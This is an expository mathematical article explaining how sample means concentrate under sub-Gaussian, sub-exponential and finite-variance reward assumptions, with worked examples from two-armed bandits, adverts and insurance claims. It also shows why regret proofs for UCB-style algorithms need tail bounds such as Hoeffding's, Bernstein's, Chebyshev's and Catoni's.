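# Sub-Gaussian and finite-variance assumptions on rewards: how sample means concentrate and how bandit and reinforcement-learning proofs use it

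## Learning from running averages: what a proof has to guarantee

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. In each round, a learner (in practice, an algorithm) chooses one of a fixed number of options, called arms, and receives a reward, a random number drawn from that arm's probability distribution. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over all rounds, so the learner has to use some rounds to find out which arm is best, but as few as possible.

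William R. Thompson introduced the bandit problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a fixed allocation keeps giving patients the worse drug even after evidence begins to show that it is worse. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and then in people, for whom they commissioned a slot machine with two levers, a "two-armed bandit". Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) recount this history in the standard textbook, *Bandit Algorithms*, and list current uses, including advert placement, news recommendation and pricing.

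Many bandit algorithms keep a running average of the rewards from each arm. Proofs about these algorithms need a bound on how far that average can be from the arm's true mean, and the bound depends on what one assumes about the rewards. The usual assumption is that they are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large deviations are as rare as under a bell curve. A much weaker assumption is that they have finite variance, which allows occasional enormous values.

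### Two arms, ten pulls

Lattimore and Szepesvári start from a machine with two levers and five pulls of each:

| | Pull 1 | Pull 2 | Pull 3 | Pull 4 | Pull 5 | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $4 |
| Right arm | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 |

Twenty pulls remain. Should the learner stay with the left arm, or was the right arm just unlucky?

The horizon T is the total number of rounds, here 30. In round t the learner chooses arm A_t and receives reward X_t. Arm i has a true mean μ_i, and μ* is the largest true mean. The gap Δ_i = μ* − μ_i is the expected loss from pulling arm i once instead of the best arm. N_i(t) is the number of pulls of arm i up to round t, and the sample mean μ̂_i(t) is the average reward from those pulls. After the ten pulls above, both counts are 5. The learner can compute the counts and sample means but doesn't know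 the true means or gaps.

Suppose the left arm pays $10 with probability 0.3 and the right arm pays $10 with probability 0.4. The true means are $3 and $4, so the right arm is better and the left arm's gap is $1. Ten pulls are very little evidence of which arm is better, because about one run in six gives a record at least as misleading as the table, with two or more wins on the left and at most one on the right.

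### Regret

Regret measures what ignorance costs. It is the expected difference between always pulling the best arm and doing what the learner did:

R_T = Tμ* − E[X_1 + … + X_T].

Almost every proof in the field first rewrites this quantity. The learner chooses exactly one arm per round, so the shortfall splits by arm. Write 1{A_t = i} for the indicator that equals 1 when the learner chooses arm i in round t and 0 otherwise. Then

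Tμ* − (X_1 + … + X_T) = Σ_i Σ_t (μ* − X_t) · 1{A_t = i}.

Once the learner has chosen arm i, the expected reward is μ_i. Each term therefore has expectation Δ_i · P(A_t = i). Summing the probabilities over rounds gives the expected number of pulls, and so

R_T = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i(T)].

The counts are random even for a deterministic algorithm, because its choices depend on earlier rewards. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define regret as the random sum Σ_i Δ_i N_i(T) and then take its expectation, which leads to the same bounds on expected regret.

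A learner on the two-lever machine pulls each arm five times, then commits to the arm with the higher sample mean for the remaining 20 pulls, flipping a coin if the means tie. It commits to the worse arm, the left one, about 37 percent of the time. The expected number of left pulls is 5 + 20 × 0.37, or about 12.5, and each loses $1 on average, so the regret is about $12.50. Choosing at random throughout would give a regret of $15. Proving that an algorithm has small regret therefore means proving that it rarely pulls bad arms, especially very bad ones.

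Reinforcement learning uses a richer model, the Markov decision process. It adds states, such as the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient, and transitions, which are the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. Each action affects the states the learner will face later, so the immediate reward is not enough to choose an action by. The learner therefore compares values, where the value of a state is the expected total reward from there onward under a given rule for choosing actions. When the process has no end, later rewards count for less, to keep the total finite. A bandit is the special case with a single state, and Chen and colleagues treat it first because the ideas are easiest to see there.

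### Variance, tails and intervals

The variance σ² of a reward is its expected squared distance from its mean. The right arm has a mean of $4, so a win is $6 from the mean and a loss is $4 from it. The variance is therefore 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 16 = 24, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about $4.90. Averaging n independent rewards divides the variance by n, so the mean of five pulls has standard deviation √(24/5), or about $2.19. This is more than twice the gap the learner has to detect.

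Variance describes the typical size of an error, but a proof needs the probability of a large error, called the tail probability. The upper tail probability is P(μ̂ ≥ μ + ε), and the lower is P(μ̂ ≤ μ − ε). For five pulls of the right arm, the probability that the sample mean is $2 or less is 0.34. Most of the difficulty arises because two distributions can have the same variance but very different tails.

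A tail bound on the sample mean gives a confidence interval for the true mean. If the sample mean μ̂ lies within a radius r of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error probability, then the interval from μ̂ − r to μ̂ + r contains the true mean with at least that probability. The interval is random because it depends on the data, while the true mean is fixed.

The textbook method for building such an interval uses the central limit theorem. If the variance is finite, the error of a sample mean becomes closer to Gaussian as n grows. For δ = 0.05, the radius is 1.96σ/√n. After five pulls of the right arm, this gives $2 ± $4.30, even if the learner knows σ. Shrinking the radius to half the gap would take about 370 pulls.

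Jamieson (2021), in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*, begins with this recipe and then drops it because it holds only in the limit. Lattimore and Szepesvári reject the folk rule that 30 observations are enough. Their counterexample is a 0-or-1 reward that equals 1 with probability about 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For example, if each visitor to a web page has a 1 in 30 chance of buying something, the probability of four or more purchases among 30 visitors is about 1.7 percent. The Gaussian curve with the same mean and variance gives about 0.1 percent. An error of this kind is tolerable when δ is 0.05, but bandit proofs need a δ that is many orders of magnitude smaller.

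### Why the error probability must be tiny

Jamieson works through the simplest case, an A/B test: pull each of two arms τ times, then play the better-looking one for the rest of the horizon. With sub-Gaussian rewards of variance proxy 1 (a constant that plays the part of the variance) and a known gap Δ, he takes τ = 8Δ⁻² log(4/δ), rounded up. This makes each radius at most Δ/2, just enough to tell the arms apart. The regret is then at most about

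8Δ⁻¹ log(4/δ) + TΔδ.

The first term is the regret from testing. The second is the regret from picking the worse arm, which happens with probability up to δ and adds Δ in nearly every remaining round.

With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, testing at the customary δ = 0.05 takes 141 pulls per arm and adds about 70 to the regret bound, while the failure term adds 250. At δ = 1/T, testing takes 340 pulls per arm and adds about 170, but the failure term falls to 0.5. The bound drops from roughly 320 to 170. Reducing δ by a factor of 500 takes only 2.4 times as many pulls because the number of pulls grows logarithmically in 1/δ.

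That learner uses its intervals once, but a UCB algorithm uses every arm's interval in every round, because it always chooses the arm whose sample mean plus radius is largest. If a run of low rewards puts the best arm's whole interval below its true mean, the algorithm may stop pulling that arm. It then gets no new rewards to correct the estimate, so this single failure can keep it from the best arm until the horizon.

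The proof therefore has to cover many intervals at once. The best arm may have 1, 2 or up to T pulls behind it when the algorithm looks, and each possible count has its own interval. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so if each interval fails with probability δ, the chance that any of the T intervals fails is at most Tδ. A failure costs at most TΔ, where Δ now stands for the largest gap. The contribution to regret is at most

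TΔ × Tδ = T²Δδ,

and keeping this below a constant for every horizon requires δ of order 1/T². Asking for the intervals of all K arms to hold together multiplies the number of events by K and pushes δ lower still.

Lattimore and Szepesvári set the failure probability δ to 1/T² in their first analysis of UCB. Chen and colleagues let each interval fail with probability δ/T², where δ is a separate confidence parameter. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses t⁻² in round t, so the learner doesn't need to know the horizon.

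With δ = 1/T², the allowed failure probability is one in a million for a thousand rounds and one in a trillion for a million rounds. How the radius grows as δ shrinks therefore matters as much as how it falls with n. For sub-Gaussian rewards whose variance proxy equals σ², the exponential tail bound gives a two-sided radius of 2.7σ/√n at δ = 0.05 and 5.4σ/√n at one in a million. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a known bound σ² on the variance, gives 4.5σ/√n and 1,000σ/√n at the same levels. Both radii shrink like 1/√n, and at the 5 percent level a practitioner might not care much which one to use. But at δ = 1/T² the Chebyshev radius is σT/√n. Since no arm can receive more than T pulls, that radius never falls below σ√T, which is too wide to separate arms whose gap is a fixed number.

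### Three assumptions about rewards

The table lists the commonly used assumptions from strongest to weakest. In each case, the learner is given the constant in the last column.

| Assumption | Condition on a reward X with mean μ | Everyday example | Known constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | X always lies between a and b | Whether a visitor clicks an advert, scored 0 or 1 | a and b |
| Sub-Gaussian | E exp(λ(X − μ)) ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real λ | The reading of a kitchen scale with bell-shaped errors | v, the variance proxy |
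| Finite variance | E(X − μ)² ≤ σ² | The size of a home insurance claim | σ² |

Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian. For rewards between a and b, Hoeffding's lemma gives the proxy v = (b − a)²/4, which is 1/4 for rewards between 0 and 1 and 25 for the two-lever machine. The machine's right arm has variance 24, so the proxy is close there, but it can be much larger than the variance. A click that happens once in a hundred views has variance 0.0099, and the lemma still gives 1/4 because it uses only the range.

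Sub-Gaussian rewards in turn always have a finite variance, at most v. Neither converse holds. The scale's readings are sub-Gaussian but not bounded, because Gaussian errors have no upper limit. Insurance claims are mostly small but occasionally very large, as when a house burns down. If the chance of a claim above x falls off like 1/x³, the variance is finite, but E exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ, so no v satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition. Distributions with lighter tails can also fail to be sub-Gaussian. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of the exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times. When its mean is 1, E exp(λX) is infinite for every λ ≥ 1.

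Each weaker assumption admits more distributions and tells the learner less, and the guarantees for the sample mean get worse. A finite variance does not make the sample mean sub-Gaussian at a given sample size, even when the learner knows σ². *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) states that for every sample size and confidence level, some distribution with variance σ² makes the sample mean perform badly. This does not contradict the central limit theorem, which holds one distribution fixed while the sample size n grows. The distribution on which the sample mean performs badly can change with n, and a proof about a learner that does not know its distribution has to cover every distribution the assumption allows.

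Bubeck and colleagues proved that a known bound on the rewards' second moment is enough to achieve regret of the same order as under sub-Gaussian rewards, if the algorithm replaces the sample mean with a different estimator.

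## Sub-Gaussian rewards and the exponential tail bound

If rewards are sub-Gaussian, the ordinary sample mean is accurate enough for a regret proof. Recall that a reward X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy v if

E exp(λ(X − μ)) ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real λ.

The left side is the moment generating function of the centred reward X − μ. The right side is the same function for a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. The exponential gives large positive errors much more weight when λ is positive. At λ = 1, for example, an error of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as an error of zero. Bounding the expectation therefore limits how often large errors can occur. The bound for positive λ limits how often rewards fall far above the mean, and the bound for negative λ does the same for rewards far below it.

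### Chernoff's method

Suppose a learner has n independent rewards X_1, …, X_n from one arm with mean μ, with n fixed in advance. Let S = (X_1 − μ) + … + (X_n − μ) be the sum of the errors. The sample mean exceeds μ by at least η exactly when S ≥ nη. For any λ > 0, this is the same event as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnη), because the exponential function is increasing.

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random variable Y is at least c with probability at most E[Y]/c. With Y = exp(λS), it gives

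P(μ̂ ≥ μ + η) ≤ exp(−λnη) · E exp(λS).

Since S is a sum, exp(λS) is a product, and independence turns the expectation of the product into a product of n expectations. By the sub-Gaussian condition, each of them is at most exp(λ²v/2). Hence

P(μ̂ ≥ μ + η) ≤ exp(nλ²v/2 − nλη).

This holds for every positive λ, so the best bound comes from the λ that makes the exponent smallest. The exponent is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at λ = η/v, which gives

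P(μ̂ ≥ μ + η) ≤ exp(−nη²/(2v)).

The same argument with −X in place of X bounds the lower tail. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for η gives the one-sided radius

√(2v log(1/δ)/n).

A two-sided interval has log(2/δ) in place of log(1/δ). The learner has to know v, or an upper bound on it, to compute either interval. At δ = 1/T², the one-sided radius is √(4v log T/n), so increasing the number of rounds T from a thousand to a million, with n fixed, widens it by a factor of only √2.

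The right arm of the two-lever machine has a proxy of 25. After 5 pulls, the exponential bound on the probability that its sample mean is $2 or less is 0.67, and the true probability is 0.34. After 100 pulls, the bound is 0.00034 and the true probability is about 0.000016. The bound is then about 20 times too large, but it is much tighter than the 0.06 that Chebyshev's inequality gives.

The proxy of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their proxies, because the errors' moment generating functions multiply. LeanBandits' *Concentration inequalities*, part of a project to write bandit theory in a form that a proof checker can verify, uses this rule to compare two arms directly. If both arms have proxy v and the learner pulls each m times, the difference between their sample means has proxy 2v/m. The worse arm's sample mean is therefore at least as high as the better arm's with probability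 at most exp(−mΔ²/(4v)). In Jamieson's A/B test, with v = 1, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 1/10,000, the direct comparison takes 148 pulls per arm, compared with 340 for two separate intervals.

The derivation requires n to be fixed in advance. A bandit algorithm uses earlier rewards to decide how often to pull an arm, so proofs about it use martingale versions of the argument, which handle one reward at a time, conditional on the past.

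### Other definitions, other constants

Papers define sub-Gaussian rewards in several ways. For a reward X with mean zero, each of these conditions is equivalent to the one above:

- Tails: P(|X| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²) for every t > 0.
- Squared exponential: E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2.
- Moments: (E|X|^p)^(1/p) ≤ K√p for every p ≥ 1.

*On the Log-Sobolev Constant of Log-Concave Vectors* (2023) states that the sub-Gaussian conditions on tails, squared exponentials and moment generating functions are equivalent. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the condition on moments as an alternative definition and warns that such compact notation can leave unknown constants in confidence intervals. The constant K differs from one condition to the next, but only by a factor that does not depend on the distribution.

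Converting a variance proxy to a tail bound and back can make the proxy much larger. A proxy of 1 implies the tail bound P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2), but a standard calculation starting from that bound alone gives only a proxy of 5. No calculation could guarantee a proxy below 2, because some distributions that satisfy the bound have variance 2.

Leskelä and Zhukov (2025), in *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter*, proved that if K is the smallest constant satisfying the squared-exponential condition, the smallest valid proxy lies between 0.375K² and 0.693K². Neither bound can be improved, because a Gaussian reward attains the lower one and a reward that is 1 or −1 with equal probability attains the upper one. Earlier papers had upper bounds as loose as 8K². A learner given only K needs more than 11 times as many pulls to reach a given radius if it sets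 v = 8K² instead of v = 0.693K².

The moment condition can be worse. *Tight Non-Asymptotic Inference via Sub-Gaussian Intrinsic Moment Norm* (Zhang, Wei and Cheng, 2023) compares the intervals that different definitions produce. An interval based on a common moment-based norm multiplies that norm by an extra factor of √(10e), or about 5.2. The norm is 0.71 for a standard Gaussian, so the interval is 3.7 times as wide as it should be. The paper instead divides each even moment by the corresponding moment of a standard Gaussian before comparing them. The square of the resulting norm is a valid proxy for any symmetric reward, and 17/12 times that square is valid for any other, so the interval is only a little wider than it should be.

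These factors don't change how the radius depends on n or δ, so a regret bound stated up to a constant is the same under every definition. But an algorithm needs a specific constant to compute the radius.

### Hoeffding's lemma and inequality

For a reward between a and b, the range supplies that number, because Hoeffding's lemma gives the proxy (b − a)²/4.

The proof of the lemma uses the logarithm of the moment generating function, ψ(λ) = log E exp(λ(X − μ)). Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative at λ is the variance X would have if each outcome x had its probability multiplied by exp(λx) and all the probabilities were then rescaled to sum to 1. Under these new probabilities, X still lies between a and b.

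No random variable in that range has a variance above (b − a)²/4. Every outcome lies within (b − a)/2 of the midpoint, so the expected squared distance from the midpoint is at most (b − a)²/4, and the expected squared distance from the mean is never larger than that. Taylor's theorem then gives

ψ(λ) ≤ (λ²/2) · (b − a)²/4,

which is the sub-Gaussian condition with v = (b − a)²/4. Putting this proxy into the tail bound gives Hoeffding's inequality,

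P(μ̂ ≥ μ + η) ≤ exp(−2nη²/(b − a)²),

and the one-sided radius (b − a)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

### How far the proxy can exceed the variance

A Taylor expansion shows that the variance proxy v is at least the variance σ². For λ near zero, the left side of the sub-Gaussian condition is 1 + λ²σ²/2 plus terms of order λ³, with no linear term because the centred reward has mean zero. The right side is 1 + λ²v/2 plus terms of order λ⁴. Subtracting 1 from both sides, dividing by λ²/2 and letting λ go to zero gives σ² ≤ v.

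Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, use the function

h(λ) = (2/λ²) log E exp(λ(X − μ)).

A number v is a valid proxy exactly when h(λ) ≤ v for every λ. For a bounded reward, the smallest valid proxy, called the optimal proxy, is therefore the maximum of h. Since h(0) equals the variance, the gap between the optimal proxy and the variance is the maximum of h minus h(0).

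For a Bernoulli reward, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the maximum is at λ = 2 log((1 − p)/p), and the optimal proxy is

(1 − 2p)/(2 log((1 − p)/p)).

Kearns and Saul derived the underlying inequality in 1998. Arbel and colleagues proved that h has no other critical point, which earlier work had left open.

| p | Variance | Optimal proxy | Hoeffding's proxy | Optimal proxy ÷ variance |
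|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.182 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.107 | 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.072 | 0.25 | 72 |

The ratio in the last column has no upper limit, because as p shrinks, the variance falls in proportion to p, while the optimal proxy falls only like 1/(2 log(1/p)). For an advert with a click rate of 1 percent, h peaks at λ ≈ 9.2, where a click has 9,801 times the weight of a non-click. Clicks then make up 99 percent of the expectation, although they add only about 0.01 to the variance.

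All of the excess comes from the upper tail. When p is below 1/2, the sub-Gaussian condition holds for every negative λ with v equal to the variance, so the sample mean falls short of μ by at least η with probability at most exp(−nη²/(2p(1 − p))). This lower-tail bound is useful for UCB, which incurs the most regret when it underestimates the best arm.

The learner doesn't know p, but an upper limit on it can be enough. In *On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data*, Sharma, Basu and colleagues (2021) study a learner that starts with limits on each arm's mean, obtained from logs of past decisions. For rewards between 0 and 1 whose mean is at most u ≤ 1/2, they prove the lower-tail bound exp(−nη²/(2u(1 − u))). With u = 0.01, this bound is exp(−nη²/0.0198), while Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−nη²/0.5).

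### Bernstein's inequality: variance and range together

A bound on both tails can also use the variance directly. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) motivates this with rare events: the rarer the event, the more tightly the sum should concentrate, yet Hoeffding's bound stays the same. Bernstein's inequality combines the variance σ² with a limit c on how far a reward can lie from its mean:

P(μ̂ ≥ μ + η) ≤ exp(−nη²/(2σ² + 2cη/3)).

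The proof is Chernoff's method with a different estimate of the moment generating function. In the power series for exp(λ(X − μ)), the term of order k contains (X − μ)^k, which is at most c^(k−2)(X − μ)². Every term after the linear one therefore has expectation at most σ² times a known number. Summing the series gives

E exp(λ(X − μ)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2(1 − λc/3))) for 0 < λ < 3/c,

and the choice λ = η/(σ² + cη/3) leads to the inequality. For small η, the term 2σ² dominates the denominator, and the bound is close to that for a Gaussian with the true variance. For large η, the term 2cη/3 dominates, and the bound decays like exp(−3nη/(2c)), which is exponential in η but no longer Gaussian.

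If the learner knows that the variance for the advert with the 1 percent click rate is 0.0099, but doesn't know the mean, it sets c = 1, the full range. Bernstein's bound is then smaller than Hoeffding's when 0.0198 + 0.667η < 0.5, which holds for every η below 0.72. Hoeffding's inequality requires 23,026 views to ensure that the sample mean reaches 2 percent with probability at most 0.01, while the optimal proxy requires 9,822 and Bernstein's inequality 1,219.

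Solving for the radius gives a slightly looser but convenient form:

√(2σ² log(1/δ)/n) + 2c log(1/δ)/(3n).

For the advert, this radius is smaller than Hoeffding's once n exceeds about 1.4 log(1/δ). When δ is one in a million, that takes 20 views. The table gives the one-sided radii for that δ.

| Views | Hoeffding | Optimal proxy | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
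| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

At 10 views, Bernstein's radius is larger than the reward's range because the range term is still large. That term shrinks like 1/n and the variance term like 1/√n, so the variance term eventually dominates. In this example, Hoeffding's interval is five times as wide as Bernstein's in the long run. If the variance is zero, only the range term remains and the radius shrinks like 1/n.

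Another bound for rewards between 0 and 1 applies Chernoff's method to the exact moment generating function of a Bernoulli reward. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) compares this Bernoulli-KL bound with Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities by the variance information each uses. Hoeffding's inequality uses σ² ≤ 1/4, the Bernoulli-KL bound uses σ² ≤ μ(1 − μ), and Bernstein's inequality uses σ² itself. For clicks, σ² equals μ(1 − μ), so Bernstein's inequality uses no extra information, and the Bernoulli-KL bound needs slightly fewer views, 1,177. Bernstein's inequality is much better for a reward that is always 0.49 or 0.51 when the learner knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, because the reward's variance is at most 0.0001 while μ(1 − μ) is about 0.25.

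Learners rarely know the variance. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) replaces the variance in Bernstein's inequality with an estimate from the data, which makes the 1/n term larger. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms use Bernstein's inequality to set exploration bonuses.

### Which rewards qualify

Hoeffding's lemma covers every bounded reward, but the variance proxy v it gives can be too large to be useful. If an insurer caps claims at $1 million and the learner knows only the cap, √v is $500,000. The one-sided radius after 1,000 claims is then about $39,000 at δ = 0.05, even if nearly all claims are under $5,000.

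Gaussian rewards satisfy the condition with equality when v = σ². Three other common distributions do not satisfy it for any v:

- **Exponential.** With mean 1, the density falls like exp(−x), so it cannot offset the growth of exp(λx) once λ reaches 1.
- **Lognormal.** The reward is exp(Z) for a Gaussian Z. As z grows, exp(λ exp(z)) grows much faster than the Gaussian density falls, so the moment generating function is infinite for every λ > 0. All the moments are finite, so finite moments of every order do not make a reward sub-Gaussian.
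- **Pareto.** The probability of a reward above x falls like a power, x^(−a), and exp(λx) outgrows every power of x. Moments of order a and above are infinite too, so the variance is finite only if a > 2.

The exponential distribution misses by much less than the other two, because its moment generating function is finite near zero. A reward is sub-exponential if, for some v and α,

E exp(λ(X − μ)) ≤ exp(λ²v/2) whenever |λ| ≤ 1/α.

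(Some papers on heavy tails use "subexponential" for nearly the opposite property, a tail that decays more slowly than any exponential.) Chernoff's method still works, but λ = η/v is allowed only when η ≤ v/α. For larger η, the largest allowed value, λ = 1/α, gives the bound exp(−nη/(2α)). The one-sided radius is therefore the larger of √(2v log(1/δ)/n) and 2α log(1/δ)/n.

Exponential rewards with mean 1 satisfy the condition with v = 2 and α = 2. At δ = one in a million, the radius has the sub-Gaussian form from 56 pulls onward. A bandit proof can therefore use the ordinary sample mean for sub-exponential rewards, with wider intervals for the first few dozen pulls. This does not work for lognormal or Pareto rewards, because their moment generating functions are infinite at every positive λ.

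Data can give some indication of whether rewards are sub-Gaussian. The largest of n independent sub-Gaussian rewards grows no faster than order √(log n), while the largest of n exponential rewards grows like log n. Zhang and colleagues check for this difference by plotting the running maximum against √(log j + 1), where j is the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, the edge of the plot is roughly straight for Gaussian data and curves upward for exponential data. They caution that the plot has little value for small samples, which look bounded whatever their source. Even a large sample cannot rule out a rare, huge reward that has not yet occurred.

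### Strict sub-Gaussianity and the symbol σ²

A reward is strictly sub-Gaussian if its variance is a valid proxy. Gaussian rewards, fair coin flips and rewards distributed uniformly over an interval are all strictly sub-Gaussian. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, show that the same is true of rewards distributed uniformly over equally spaced points. For example, a star rating that takes each value from 1 to 5 with equal probability has variance 2, so its optimal proxy is 2, while Hoeffding's lemma gives 4. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2023), in *Strictly subgaussian probability distributions*, show that sums of independent strictly sub-Gaussian variables are strictly sub-Gaussian, so their sample means are too.

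Most rewards lack this property. The function h equals the variance at zero, and it can peak there only if the third central moment E(X − μ)³ is zero and the fourth, E(X − μ)⁴, is at most 3σ⁴. The third central moment of a Bernoulli reward is zero only at p = 1/2.

A reward is strictly sub-Gaussian when its optimal variance proxy equals its variance, and symmetry does not guarantee this. Consider a reward that is 1 or −1 with probability p each and 0 otherwise. Atouani and colleagues prove that it is strictly sub-Gaussian if and only if p ≥ 1/6. At p = 0.01, its variance is 0.02 but its optimal proxy is about 0.109. Asymmetric rewards can also be strictly sub-Gaussian, and Arbel and colleagues construct one that takes three values.

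Many papers nevertheless write σ² for the proxy and call a reward "σ²-sub-Gaussian", as LeanBandits does. Others write "σ-sub-Gaussian" for the same condition, so a "4-sub-Gaussian" reward may have a proxy of 4 or 16, and the radius is twice as large with 16. Sharma and colleagues call the constants in their tail bounds variance bounds, and once call such a constant the true variance. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) avoids confusing the proxy with the variance by writing c² for a general proxy and σ² only when the two are equal.

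The sub-Gaussian tail bound can be false if σ² is taken to be the variance. For the advert with the 1 percent click rate, the probability of two or more clicks in ten views is 0.0043. Setting σ² to the variance, 0.0099, gives a bound of about one in 80 million. With the optimal proxy, 0.107, the bound is 0.18, which is valid but loose.

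## What finite variance alone gives the sample mean

If we assume only that a reward's variance is at most σ², Chernoff's method may fail because the moment generating function can be infinite. Chebyshev's inequality still bounds the error of the sample mean. Under this assumption, no bound for the sample mean is noticeably better at small error probabilities than Chebyshev's, which is too weak for the usual UCB proof.

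### Chebyshev's inequality

Take n independent rewards with mean μ and variance at most σ², with n fixed in advance. The expected squared error of the sample mean is

E(μ̂ − μ)² = (1/n²) Σ_s E(X_s − μ)² ≤ σ²/n,

because independence makes the expected product of two different errors zero. The error is at least η in absolute value exactly when its square is at least η². Markov's inequality for the squared error therefore gives

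P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ η) ≤ σ²/(nη²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives the radius σ/√(δn). The learner has to know σ², or an upper bound on it, to compute this radius.

Chernoff's method also uses Markov's inequality, but applies it to the exponential of the error instead of the square. The square grows much more slowly, so a bound on its expectation restricts large errors much less, and Chebyshev's bound falls only like 1/η².

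Suppose σ = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Chebyshev's radius is 31.6. If the rewards are also sub-Gaussian with v = 1, the one-sided radius is 0.166. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, also gives 31.6, so bounding only one tail doesn't close the gap. The learner would need about 36 million rewards to bring Chebyshev's radius down to 0.166.

### Rewards that attain the bound

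An example in the appendix of Bubeck and colleagues' paper shows that the proof is not just loose. The reward is 1/γ with probability γ² and 0 otherwise, so its second moment is exactly 1. To produce a deviation of at least η, they choose γ = 1/(2nη). For n = 1,000 and η = 0.5, the reward is 1,000 with probability one in a million.

This reward has mean 0.001 and variance 0.999999. In 1,000 draws, the large reward appears with probability about 0.001, and when it does, it moves the sample mean from 0 to 1. The table compares the true probability that the sample mean exceeds μ by at least 0.5 with several bounds.

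| | Probability of a deviation of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.001 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 0.004 |
| Bernstein's inequality, with c = 1,000 | 0.47 |
| Sub-Gaussian bound with the optimal proxy, v ≈ 36,200 | 0.997 |
| Sub-Gaussian bound with v = 1, which is not valid here | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

The reward is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, but its smallest valid variance proxy is about 36,200 times its variance. The exponential bound with that proxy holds but is too loose to be useful, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the tightest of the valid bounds. At a deviation of 0.999, Chebyshev's bound exceeds the true probability by less than half a percent.

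Catoni (2010) proved in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* that something similar happens at every small δ. He uses a reward that takes the values nη and −nη with probability σ²/(2n²η²) each, and is otherwise 0. Its variance is σ², and a single non-zero reward moves the sample mean by exactly η. In the running example, η = 31.6, so the extreme values are about ±31,600, each with probability 5 in 10 billion. The probability that one of them appears in 1,000 draws is almost exactly 10⁻⁶.

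For any δ up to 1/e, Catoni's argument gives a distribution with variance σ² for which, with probability at least δ,

|μ̂ − μ| ≥ (σ/√(δn)) · (1 − eδ/n)^((n−1)/2).

An interval around the sample mean must have at least this radius to be valid for every distribution with variance σ². The table shows how close this lower bound is to Chebyshev's radius when σ = 1 and n = 1,000.

| δ | Smallest possible radius is at least | Chebyshev's radius | Sub-Gaussian two-sided radius, v = 1 |
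|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.316 | 0.103 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.123 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 31.6 | 31.6 | 0.170 |

This problem does not show up in the mean squared error. The sample mean of 1,000 rewards with variance 1 has a mean squared error of 0.001, whether the rewards are Gaussian or follow Catoni's three-point distribution. Catoni notes that the sample mean has the lowest worst-case mean squared error of any estimator, so statisticians who judged estimators by this measure had no reason to look for another.

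These examples are extreme, and the sample mean of a typical heavy-tailed reward concentrates better than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. Suppose insurance claims are at least $1,000, and the chance of a claim above x thousand dollars is 1/x³. In thousands of dollars, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. The average of 1,000 claims is too high by $1,000 or more mainly when one claim exceeds about $1 million, which happens with probability about 1,000 × 1,000⁻³, or one in a million. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the true one-sided radius is therefore about $1,000. Chebyshev's inequality gives $27,400, while the exponential formula with the variance in place of v gives $144, which is about seven times too small.

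The heavier the tail, the worse the sample mean does. If only the moment E|X − μ|^(1+ε) is finite, with a known bound M and ε between 0 and 1, Bubeck and colleagues prove a one-sided radius of

(3M/(δn^ε))^(1/(1+ε)).

The proof considers two cases: either some reward is more than nη from the mean, or none is, and Chebyshev's inequality applies to the truncated rewards. At ε = 1 the radius is √3 times Chebyshev's. A reward that is 1/γ with probability γ^(1+ε) and 0 otherwise shows that the order of this bound is right for every ε.

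### Why the central limit theorem does not help

The central limit theorem applies to every reward with finite variance, and its limit has the Gaussian tails that a regret proof needs. But the theorem does not give the number of draws needed for the sample mean to get close to that limit. For the reward that is 1,000 with probability one in a million, the sample mean of 1,000 draws is 0 with probability 0.999, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. It gets close only after the large reward has appeared many times, which takes tens of millions of draws. A reward of a million with probability 10⁻¹² also has variance close to 1, but it needs a million times as many draws.

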